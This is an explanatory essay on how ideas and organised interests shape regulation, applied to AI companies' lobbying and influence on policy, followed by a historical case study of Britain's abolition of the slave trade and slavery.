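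The model has a rich minority and a poorer majority. A new policy benefits the rich whatever happens, but benefits the majority only if the world works in a certain way. Suppose the policy is light regulation of AI in the workplace, and a worker who now earns $100 a day would earn $120 if AI raises wages and $80 if it lowers them. A worker who thinks AI has a 40% chance of raising wages expects to earn $96 and votes against the policy. If advertising raises that estimate to 60%, the worker expects $104 and votes for it, although nothing about AI has changed. In the model, a successful message works by blocking evidence that the voter would otherwise take in.

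An identity message can win a voter's support even for a policy he expects to lose money from. Ash and colleagues model a voter's satisfaction as income plus a term for identity, which is zero in quiet times but large when voters think their group is under threat. A worker who expects a policy to cost him $4 a day may still vote for the party behind it if he feels threatened and values having his own group in power at more than $4 a day. Worldview and identity messages can reinforce each other, because a worldview message that reduces the loss he expects leaves less for the identity message to outweigh.

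To test the model, Ash and colleagues studied 60,000 television advertisements from American campaigns between 2000 and 2018. They compared places where imports from China had destroyed many jobs with places that the imports had hardly affected. In the worst-hit places, Republican candidates advertised more on gun rights and on moral questions such as abortion, and more often combined moral themes with taxes and deficits. The change came only after the job losses. Gallup's surveys of what voters considered the most important problem did not show a matching shift, which suggests that politicians were supplying these messages rather than responding to voter demand. The study does not measure whether the advertisements changed any law.

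Mukand and Rodrik also argued in 2018 that ideas can harm the interests that spread them. For example, exporters might finance a party that wins votes for lower business taxes by appealing to national pride. Voters who have come to see politics as a contest between nations may then demand tariffs, and the exporters may lose their foreign customers. AI developers may run a similar risk when they tell investors that their models will soon transform the whole economy, because this also gives voters a reason to want control over those models.

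### When large groups win

The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a simpler guide to when a diffuse interest can win. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether people see the costs and benefits as concentrated or widely spread. When a few benefit and everyone bears the costs, he called the result client politics, which is the pattern Olson and Stigler described. When one organised group gains what another loses, as when record companies and AI developers fight over copyright, he called it interest-group politics. When nearly everyone bears the costs and receives the benefits, as with state pensions, he called it majoritarian politics.

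The remaining type, entrepreneurial politics, covers policies that benefit the public but burden a few. Olson's logic suggests these should almost never pass. Wilson thought they sometimes do because a skilled individual acts on behalf of people who have no part in making the policy, as Nader did for motorists in 1966. This person uses a scandal or crisis to stir public opinion, puts the industry on the defensive and ties the proposal to values that few politicians will oppose in public. Mandatory safety tests for frontier AI would be of this type because a handful of companies would pay for them and everyone might be safer.

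Wilson's scheme depends on how people perceive the costs, so the kind of persuasion that Mukand and Rodrik describe can change how an issue is classified. If the companies convince voters that safety tests would eliminate ordinary people's jobs or hand the lead to China, the costs no longer seem to fall on a few firms, and the issue becomes majoritarian. Changing a rule's perceived type can therefore help its opponents as much as its supporters.

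Pepper Culpepper concluded in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business power falls as an issue's **salience** rises, that is, as voters notice it and care about it more. He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers generally got the rules they wanted. Voters paid little attention, so political parties saw nothing to gain from the subject and legislators deferred to people who knew it better. He attributed the managers' success more to their expertise and this deference than to campaign donations. Business had much less control over executive pay, which made headlines.

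If this holds for AI, companies will do best in technical committees and worst in the weeks after an accident. But public attention rarely lasts, and voters could be very worried about AI while nobody outside the industry follows a dispute over which models a testing rule covers. Even when voters care a great deal, legislators may not know what rule to write, and an angry public may get a badly designed one. Culpepper's evidence also comes mainly from one area of policy in four countries, and the managers he studied did not have the political spending power of today's AI companies.

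### Who pays for the ideas

The main objection to Rodrik is that interests pay for the ideas that spread. Research institutes and advertisements cost money, and Olson's free-rider problem applies to funding them as much as to lobbying. Ash and colleagues accept much of this. They cite the Koch brothers, American industrialists who funded libertarian think tanks, and banks, which persuaded regulators that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country. They also quote Kenneth Shepsle and Roger Noll, who describe ideas as "hooks on which politicians hang their objectives".

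Rodrik replies that powerful groups in a democracy rarely win by asking openly for a favour, so they have to claim that the policy they want serves the public. Before the financial crisis of 2008, supporters of deregulation argued that it would help ordinary families, and Rodrik thinks the banks would have achieved much less if the intellectual climate had not already favoured that argument. If the banks needed the argument, their interests alone do not explain the outcome.

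This reply shows that interests need ideas, but not that ideas can beat them. A company that can always find a respectable argument for what it wants loses little by having to make one. Having to argue in public constrains companies more when outsiders can check their claims. An AI developer that publicly calls its model safe could be embarrassed by a failed test, a risk it doesn't run when it makes a private request to a senator.

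Even a public failure may do little to settle a disagreement, because people interpret it through what they already believe. Rodrik cites an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull. When unemployment suddenly rises, a Keynesian may conclude that the central bank has been too strict, while a monetarist may conclude that it has been too loose and has made employers fear inflation. Both become more confident in their original view. After the 2008 financial crisis, Rodrik observes, few people changed their minds about whether governments regulated banks too much or too little.

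Some evidence suggests that ideas influence decisions apart from what the decision-maker stands to gain. Ash and colleagues cite an earlier study by Elliott Ash and others, which found that judges who took an economics course later ruled more conservatively and used more economic reasoning in their opinions. A judge does not earn more by ruling for a company, so the course probably changed what the judges believed. But the finding also supports the objection, because anyone who can pay for such courses may be able to influence rulings without offering a judge anything.

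### Predicting which idea wins

Rodrik writes that new policy ideas can come from ambitious politicians, experience in office, people who break the existing rules, crises, and other countries. He thinks copying from abroad may matter most, because a policy that seems to have worked elsewhere is easier to adopt and to defend against lobbies at home. But a government may copy the form of a foreign agency without its effect, for example by setting up an AI safety office with no power to inspect anything.

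Nobody can use this list to forecast which idea will win or when. Crises make people more willing to try something new, but the Great Depression led to the New Deal in the United States, fascism in some European countries and socialism in others. Rodrik asks whether the interests in each country had already decided the result, but leaves the question open. He also expects luck and individual talent to play a large part, as they do in scientific discovery.

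The gap weakens his case against the interest theories. He complains that they explain reform only after the event, because when a reform passes, their defenders conclude that the interests opposing it must have been weak. But when a reform fails, a defender of ideas can always say that nobody had yet found the right bargain. To test either theory, someone would have to measure what each side wanted before each of many decisions, and then record who got it.

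## Studies that measure who influences policy

The American political scientist Martin Gilens began measuring who influences policy in the early 2000s. He took 1,779 possible changes to United States policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated how many people supported it at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

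### The middle, the affluent and organised groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page added the positions of 43 interest groups and industries and estimated how much each side's views mattered with the others' held constant. As support among the affluent (people at the 90th income percentile) went from its lowest level to its highest, the estimated chance of adoption rose by 76 percentage points. The same change among the interest groups added 56 points. Among middle-income people it added only 3, too small to distinguish from zero. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on American policy.

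Gilens and Page did not claim that middle-income Americans rarely get the policies they want. In Gilens's data, support among middle-income and affluent people has a correlation of 0.94, so the two groups almost always favor the same policies. About 12% of the variation in one group's support is separate from the other's, and any estimate of which group has more influence depends on that 12%.

Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's test tends to underestimate the influence of the middle, and reported that, in their own data, the middle got its way about as often as the affluent when the two disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on about 90% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent won 53% of the time and the middle 47%. But a near tie does not show equal influence, because each group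 would also win about half of the disputes if Congress ignored everybody and tossed a coin over each proposal.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Peter Enns of Cornell University argued that disagreements between the middle and the affluent matter less than they seem to, because the two groups can rank proposals in the same order. Suppose that 70%, 50% and 30% of the middle support three proposals, and 85%, 65% and 45% of the affluent do. A Congress that adopted only the most popular proposal would choose the same one whichever group it followed. Enns concluded that even where the groups diverge, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent.

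Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that the affluent are twice as likely as the middle to see the policies they strongly favour adopted. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this figure came from 5.1% of the proposals. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those, about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the total. Those 20 could still include important policies, because the count gives a major tax reform the same weight as a change to a minor programme.

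Both men accept that the middle class is in a weak position if it gets its way only because richer people agree with it. AI could make the two groups' interests diverge, for example by raising the value of shares, which the affluent mostly own, while lowering middle-class wages.

### A statistical trap

Because the income groups' views overlapped, Gilens kept only the proposals on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between two groups. On these proposals, policy appeared to follow the affluent and ignore everyone else. Other researchers copied the method. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the method itself produced the result. It can create Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

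Four invented proposals show how this happens.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade deal | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Tax credit for savers | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Rent cap | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Higher minimum wage | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent like the trade deal and the tax credit more than the poor do. The tax credit has 20 points more support among the poor than the trade deal, and its chance of adoption is 10 points higher. The minimum wage and the rent cap are more popular with the poor, and the minimum wage exceeds the rent cap on both measures by the same margins. So within each pair, the policy with more support among the poor has a better chance of adoption.

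Pooling all four makes the pattern disappear. Proposals with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the poor all have an average 30% chance of passing, so the poor seem to have no influence. For the affluent, the chances at the same levels of support are 20%, 30% and 40%. The pooled line for the poor is flat because the proposals that the affluent prefer pass more often and have less support among the poor. Enns shows that Gilens's real data have this structure.

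But the invented numbers also fit a Congress that listens only to the affluent. In every row, the chance of adoption equals half of the affluent's support plus 5 points. The numbers fit equally well with a Congress that responds to the poor but, for some unrelated reason, finds trade deals and tax credits easier to pass than rent caps. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle which income group has more influence. His simulations also show that failing to find unequal influence does not prove that influence is equal.

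He therefore tested the influence of the public as a whole, and found that policy change follows public preferences even after allowing for the positions of organised business and mass-membership groups. This counts against the claim that public opinion has no effect, but it does not show whether politicians would follow the public when business and the affluent both wanted something else.

A limit that matters more for AI is that these studies measure the influence of people at the 90th percentile of income, who are generally far less wealthy than the owners of AI companies. The 90th percentile of family income was just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns points out is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Page and Gilens have written that they suspect much of the influence they detected belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, but surveys reach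 too few of these people to test the idea. In this research, companies like OpenAI or Nvidia would appear only through the measure of interest groups.

### Lobbying and the status quo

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on around 2000. They interviewed people on the different sides and checked what had happened over the next four years. On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed at all. The money and staff available to each side predicted the result only weakly.

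They offer two explanations. Wealthy organisations often ended up on both sides of an issue, so their resources partly cancelled out. Existing policy also reflected earlier contests, so groups that had won in the past only had to prevent change. Such groups can keep getting their way while spending little, and a study of current spending will then find that money hardly matters.

The United States has few federal rules on frontier AI, so on most questions this bias against change benefits the companies. If a strict law passed, the bias would favor safety campaigners instead. Preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, would work against the campaigners because they would need a new act of Congress to restore what the states had passed.

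In the European Union, business seems to do worse. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, recorded the positions of more than 1,000 organisations on 70 proposals from the European Commission, which drafts the Union's laws. Citizen groups got what they wanted more often than business did. Dür and his colleagues argue that this was because companies tended to defend existing rules, while the Commission wanted new ones and citizen groups supported it.

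The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because business's success in each system depends partly on whether the procedure favours the side it usually takes. Most American bills fail, while most European Commission proposals become law in some form.

### What never reaches a vote

These studies all begin with a list that somebody else made. Gilens used questions pollsters had chosen to ask, Baumgartner used issues lobbyists were already working on, and Dür used proposals the Commission had published. The lists leave out any rule that its supporters never proposed because they expected to lose. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that keeping a subject off the agenda is a second form of power, which studies of decisions miss.

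Suppose the public wants 100 rules for AI companies, and the companies persuade legislators never to introduce 60 of them. Congress votes on the other 40 and passes 20. A study of the votes would find that the public got its way on half the rules, but it got only a fifth of what it wanted.

Counts of wins and losses can also understate the public's power, because they leave out proposals that were never made. A company won't ask Congress for complete immunity from lawsuits over deaths if it expects voters to be furious.

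Polls are also an imperfect measure of what the public wants because companies can influence public opinion. If companies have persuaded people that safety rules would cost them their jobs, polls will show little support for those rules, and a Congress that rejects them will appear to be following public opinion. A study using those polls would count this persuasion, which Mukand and Rodrik call worldview politics, as democratic responsiveness.

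### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied these earlier stages through 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts who had observed them. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and a few Europeans. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

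One interview study defined regulatory capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. This definition excludes bad rules that no company sought and good rules that companies lobbied for. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What the experts described |
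|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies steer officials towards certain risks, or argue that rules would lose a race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Universities depend on company money and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of training data and publicise helpful uses |
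| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives, or want to be close to them |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content and co-host events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promise money to candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of bodies that set technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send in more material than officials can assess |

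Companies can set the agenda simply by steering debate toward technical details. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over these details because they know more about them. The staffer compared it to disputing military strategy with the armed forces using statistics that the armed forces produce. Anyone who accepts those terms starts at a disadvantage, and a question that many citizens have a stake in is treated as one for engineers.

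The same staffer described a way to influence research without changing anyone's mind. A company can give advisory posts, professorships or time off teaching to academics who already agree with it. Those academics are sincere and nobody has bribed them, but the company's support means officials hear from them more often. This is a practical version of the objection that interests pay for the ideas that spread.

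Companies also have far more access than their critics. Wei and colleagues cite a count by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which found that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, senior European Commission officials held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. Some former officials have also joined the industry. Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticised technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have covered the company.

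Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. This differs from Stigler's account, in which established firms seek regulation to keep out rivals. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews. One economist argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most rivals out. Stigler's theory may fit AI badly for now, though it could fit better if cheaper models became serious competitors.

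Despite this influence, most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. Wei and colleagues agree that it would be premature to say so, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them mentioned.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. A list of channels may also have prompted people to mention ones they would not otherwise have thought of. The sample was small and not random. Some answers are probably out of date, because experts treated donations as important in only four interviews in early 2024, before AI companies and their investors became large spenders in American elections.

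### Who testified and what they assumed

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied agenda-setting in public hearings. She analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a United States Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and senior executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. She sorted the witnesses' and senators' statements into themes and found three assumptions that company witnesses made and senators shared.

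One assumption was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the subcommittee that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Another assumption was that nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal said of proposals to pause its development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The last was that American companies carry American values, so strict regulation would help China.

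The exchange about the pause is her best evidence of agenda-setting. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The senators invited and listened to them, but a pause still did not become an option.

Leach's evidence that the industry supplied these assumptions is weaker. She writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, although she also reports that 21 people testified. Her list labels Bengio as partly industry, which is odd because he wanted the companies to stop training their largest models. The claim that advanced AI could be worth $14 quadrillion came from Russell, a university professor. She also pairs Senator Cory Booker with an Nvidia executive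 who, like him, said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third.

Booker may have picked up the phrase elsewhere from the industry, or both men may have used a common metaphor. Transcripts cannot show where a belief came from. Comparing them with what senators said about AI before they met the companies would help, as would counting the statements that challenged each assumption.

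### Written comments to regulators

Federal agencies usually have to invite comments from anyone in the public before they issue a rule. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which well-funded participants submit so much technical material that officials depend on them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments that people had marked by hand.

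At equal length, university comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as company comments, civil society comments 2.3 times as many, and government comments 2.2 times as many, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with evidence. Companies cited mainly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave legal arguments to them.

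Companies also did not stand out for citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were companies. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information.

That conclusion is narrow. A company's comment can influence an agency without citing anything, for instance by reporting what a rule would cost the company. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also use lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and companies may save their effort for those.

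Studies of older rules differ on how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love (2026), who examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love thinks agencies do this to protect their rules from legal challenge.

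The sample also leaves out most of the general public. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, 8,327 of them from individuals, because short comments seldom contain the evidence they wanted to study. But someone with a small stake in a rule is likely to write a paragraph if they write at all, as Olson's theory would predict. The organisations that remained were the ones with staff to write long submissions.

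### Does talk of safety serve the industry?

A warning shared by AI companies and their critics may itself be a form of industry influence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that predictions of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every kind of thinking, work as a strategy for power. In his account, executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. The supposed race then gives each company a reason not to slow down, because a less careful rival might get there first.

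He argues that the warnings also draw attention away from people AI is harming now, such as warehouse staff whose movements an algorithm controls and poorly paid workers who view violent material to train filters. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which placed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a task force that focused on extreme risks. He acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms, which suggests that lawmakers can attend to both.

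In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) call safety a "decoy" that draws critics' attention while a small group of firms and investors gains control of data, chips and computing power. It has this effect whether or not anyone intends it. A researcher who spends years making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests does not change who owns the computing power, and helps to make the product easier to sell. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) argue more specifically, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

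Yew and Judge's version is the easiest to test because it predicts that safety talk will accompany voluntary standards in place of binding ones. The decoy argument is harder to test because Vertesi and colleagues also count debates about what AI is, worries about job losses and even efforts to consult affected communities as support for the industry's project. If criticism and praise both help the companies, it is hard to say what observation would count against the argument.

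People who sincerely fear catastrophe can reply that the fear is older than the AI business. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Irving John Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Many of those who hold it, like Bengio and Russell, have also asked for measures that would cost the companies money, such as a pause in training, which would be a strange request from an industry that wants to build faster. A warning may also be true even if a company repeats it for selfish reasons.

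O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later informed more practical policy. His complaint is about what happens to the ideas once companies and governments adopt them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also makes it harder to dismiss loss of control over AI systems as purely hypothetical, although it was very far from the extinction he has in mind.

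The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the companies' motives. One thought some firms sincerely want to put public health and safety first. Another thought some firms sincerely support regulation, but that more self-interested companies can take over their proposals, by accident or on purpose. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that the law costs them nothing and forces competitors to spend more.

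It can be hard to tell whether a company supports regulation out of concern for safety or out of self-interest. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license developers of powerful models. Someone who feared catastrophe might ask for this, but so might the head of a leading company who wanted to limit competition, as Stigler's theory of regulation suggests. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Their public support may be insincere, or they may want some regulation but dislike the particular rules on offer.

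## A historical case: the abolition of British slavery

Historians have long argued over why Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. If it did so because its people thought slavery was wrong, abolition is the strongest historical case of values prevailing over a profitable industry, but it is much weaker evidence if slavery had already become unprofitable.

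### The industry and its opponents

Slavery was among Britain's largest businesses in the early 1800s. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that British ships carried 52% of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4% of Britain's national income, and trade with those islands peaked at 21% of Britain's overseas trade.

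The planters, merchants and shippers who lived off this business, known as the West India interest, had few votes of their own in Parliament. Estimates put their committed supporters in the House of Commons between 1796 and 1807 at about 20 to 36, out of more than 550 members. About 30 members were committed opponents of the slave trade. Each side therefore needed votes from the uncommitted majority, many of them conservative landowners who tended to sympathise with the planters as fellow owners of property.

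Most Britons considered slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued that this changed when the American War of Independence made slavery a political embarrassment, because each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty. After Britain lost, opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore the nation's reputation. It also gave Quakers and evangelical Anglicans moral standing they could use in other causes.

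Kaufmann and Pape stress religion. Many Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, believed that God punished nations for their sins, and some people saw the loss of the American colonies as such a punishment. On either account, a moral belief was common for decades, but people did not act on it until a national defeat gave them a reason to.

### From the first petitions to the 1807 act

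Twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in May 1787 to end the slave trade. They left slavery itself alone at first, because they expected it to die out once planters could no longer buy new captives. Dissenters supplied most of the money and organisation, but the public leaders were Anglicans, whom conservatives would find less threatening. Among them, Thomas Clarkson travelled the country for the cause and William Wilberforce led it in Parliament.

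The committee relied mainly on mass petitions, which were new in British politics. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade although they expected a ban to reduce their sales in Africa.

| Campaign | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | Over 60,000, on 102 petitions | The Commons rejected a ban in 1791 |
| 1791–92 | About 390,000, on 519 petitions | The Commons voted for a gradual ban, which the Lords shelved |
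| 1814 | 750,000 | Britain sought a universal ban at the Vienna peace talks and won few concessions |
| 1833 | Nearly 1.5 million, on more than 5,000 petitions | Parliament abolished colonial slavery |

Nearly a fifth of Britain's adult men signed petitions against the slave trade in 1791–92, more people than had voted for the Parliament that received them. The Commons had defeated abolition by 163 votes to 88 in 1791 (Discovering Bristol, *Legislation in Parliament*). In April 1792 Wilberforce moved for immediate abolition, and the home secretary, Henry Dundas, added the word "gradually" to the motion (Mullen, *Henry Dundas*, 2021). The Commons then resolved to end the trade on 1 January 1796. One member recalled in 1806 that the country's "warm feelings" had spread to the Commons (speech reprinted in African Business, *Slavery*, 2011). The House of Lords did not share those feelings and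 let the measure lapse.

The French Revolution then set the campaign back by more than a decade. Although few abolitionists were republicans, republicans supported abolition, and after the execution of Louis XVI conservatives feared that any reform would lead to revolution at home. Wilberforce kept introducing bills, and UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* counts the defeat of 1805 as the eleventh in fifteen years.

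The abolitionists broke through with a narrower law, an act of May 1806 that barred British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign colonies or to colonies that Britain had captured during the war. Ministers could defend it as a war measure, since Britain would probably return the captured islands to France when peace came and had no reason to supply them with slaves first. According to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*, the act destroyed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade, and few of the trade's supporters in Parliament seemed to foresee this.

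Kaufmann and Pape think the war argument fooled nobody. When an opponent in the Lords accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville replied that if the charge were true, he would be glad of the abolition. Both accounts may be partly right. The bill attracted little notice in its early stages, but the exchange shows that at least some opponents understood it before it became law. Unlike Rodrik's policy innovations, the act gave nothing to the people who stood to lose. It probably worked by appealing to conservatives who cared more about weakening France than about the traders' profits.

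In February 1807 the Commons voted to end the rest of the slave trade by 283 votes to 16, according to CEME's *William Wilberforce* (2024). The great petition was by then fifteen years old, so it cannot explain the timing of the vote, but other circumstances had changed since. William Pitt, who as prime minister had voted for abolition but never made it government policy, died in January 1806, and the ministry that followed was determined to pass it. The naval victory at Trafalgar had made the empire safer. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, which let British conservatives support abolition as a mark of superiority over France.

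Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The religious abolitionists, nicknamed the Saints, agreed on little except slavery and had no votes to trade. The landowners who ran Parliament gave them abolition anyway, because it made an unrepresentative government look responsive and was a much smaller concession than giving the middle class the vote.

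### Emancipation and its price

The 1807 act left slavery in place. Abolitionists had hoped that planters would treat enslaved people better once they could not buy more, but the planters did not, and in 1823 the movement began to campaign for emancipation. By 1831 it had 1,300 local societies. It asked parliamentary candidates to pledge to vote for emancipation, and before the 1832 election an anti-slavery journal published a list that divided them into "pledged" and "irredeemable". Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats.

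The Reform Act of 1832 had just given many middle-class men the vote, and Dissenters now made up about 21% of the electorate. The West India interest's committed supporters in the Commons had fallen to between 12 and 19. David Brion Davis, reviewing the historians of abolition in The New York Review of Books, reports that in 1833 signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one.

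In August 1833, Parliament passed the emancipation act, which freed more than 760,000 people (Bennett and Anson, 2025, *The Compensation Agency Business*) and gave their owners £20 million, or about £26 for each person freed. HM Treasury (2018) puts the £20 million at about 40% of the government's total spending for the year, and Bennett and Anson put it at about 5% of national output. The government borrowed £15 million of it from a group of bankers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore.

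The freed people received no money. The act also made them work for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", for up to six more years. Another round of petitions and public meetings ended this system in 1838, two years early, although the leaders of both main parties had opposed the change that spring.

*The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payments to slave owners as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. Most abolitionists had opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person. Kaufmann and Pape think it passed because even a reforming Parliament consisted largely of wealthy men who would not set a precedent against private property. Parliament ended slavery but accepted the planters' claim to compensation for lost property, so emancipation does not show that a moral campaign could take an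 industry's assets without paying for them.

### Whether slavery still paid

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made the classic argument against the moral explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He held that American independence began an irreversible decline in the British Caribbean. The planters' soil was exhausted, they were deep in debt, and they produced more sugar than their protected home market could absorb. British industry was moving towards free trade and no longer needed them. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but concluded that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation", as it had demanded the end of the slave trade in 1807. If he was right, abolition was a victory of one set of economic interests over another.

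Seymour Drescher answered Williams in *Econocide* (1977) with the same trade statistics Williams had relied on. The value of British trade with the West Indies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and the islands' share of all British trade peaked in the early 1800s. The long decline began well after 1807. Drescher concluded that Parliament had destroyed a growing business, which is what his title means. Davis thinks this undercut a vital part of Williams's case, but notes that Drescher did not explain why so many people at the time believed the islands were failing. Davis suggests that they may have had older colonies such as Barbados in mind.

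Events after 1807 also support Drescher. In the 35 years after Britain stopped importing slaves, sugar production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly 25%, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. The colonies had depended on new captives because deaths among their slaves outnumbered births.

Williams's economic explanation is harder to dismiss for the abolition of slavery in 1833. By then, British planters had lost ground to Cuba and Brazil, though they still exported more sugar than the two combined. But much of their trouble came from the 1807 ban on the slave trade, so the first moral victory probably made the second easier by weakening the industry that opposed it.

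Recent work suggests that slavery had made Britain considerably richer. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth used the compensation records to find where slave owners lived. Slave-owning families might have settled in places that were growing anyway, so the economists used weather on the Atlantic crossing to find differences in wealth that arose by chance. Bad weather raised the number of captives who died, which reduced some investors' profits for reasons unrelated to their home district.

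Places with more slavery wealth had more cotton mills and a smaller share of workers in farming. Heblich and colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimate that slavery raised Britain's total income by about as much as a decade of economic growth. These findings support Williams's other argument, that slavery contributed to industrialisation. They don't show how profitable the plantations still were in 1833, and the income estimate depends on the model.

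David Eltis, whose work Davis also reviews, agrees with Drescher that abolition harmed Britain's economy, but he connects the change in values to capitalism differently. Earlier British writers had thought that only low wages or force would make the poor work, and some had even recommended enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century, employers were finding that people worked harder for higher wages and then spent them. This may help explain why conservative statesmen came to accept abolition. On this view, an economic change shaped people's values without any industry lobbying for the result. Such an influence is difficult to prove or rule out.

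### What abolition cost and why Britain kept paying

Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading, by treaty, bribery and naval force. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and this campaign cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 and led to about 5,000 British deaths, most of them from disease. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national output between 1975 and 1996.

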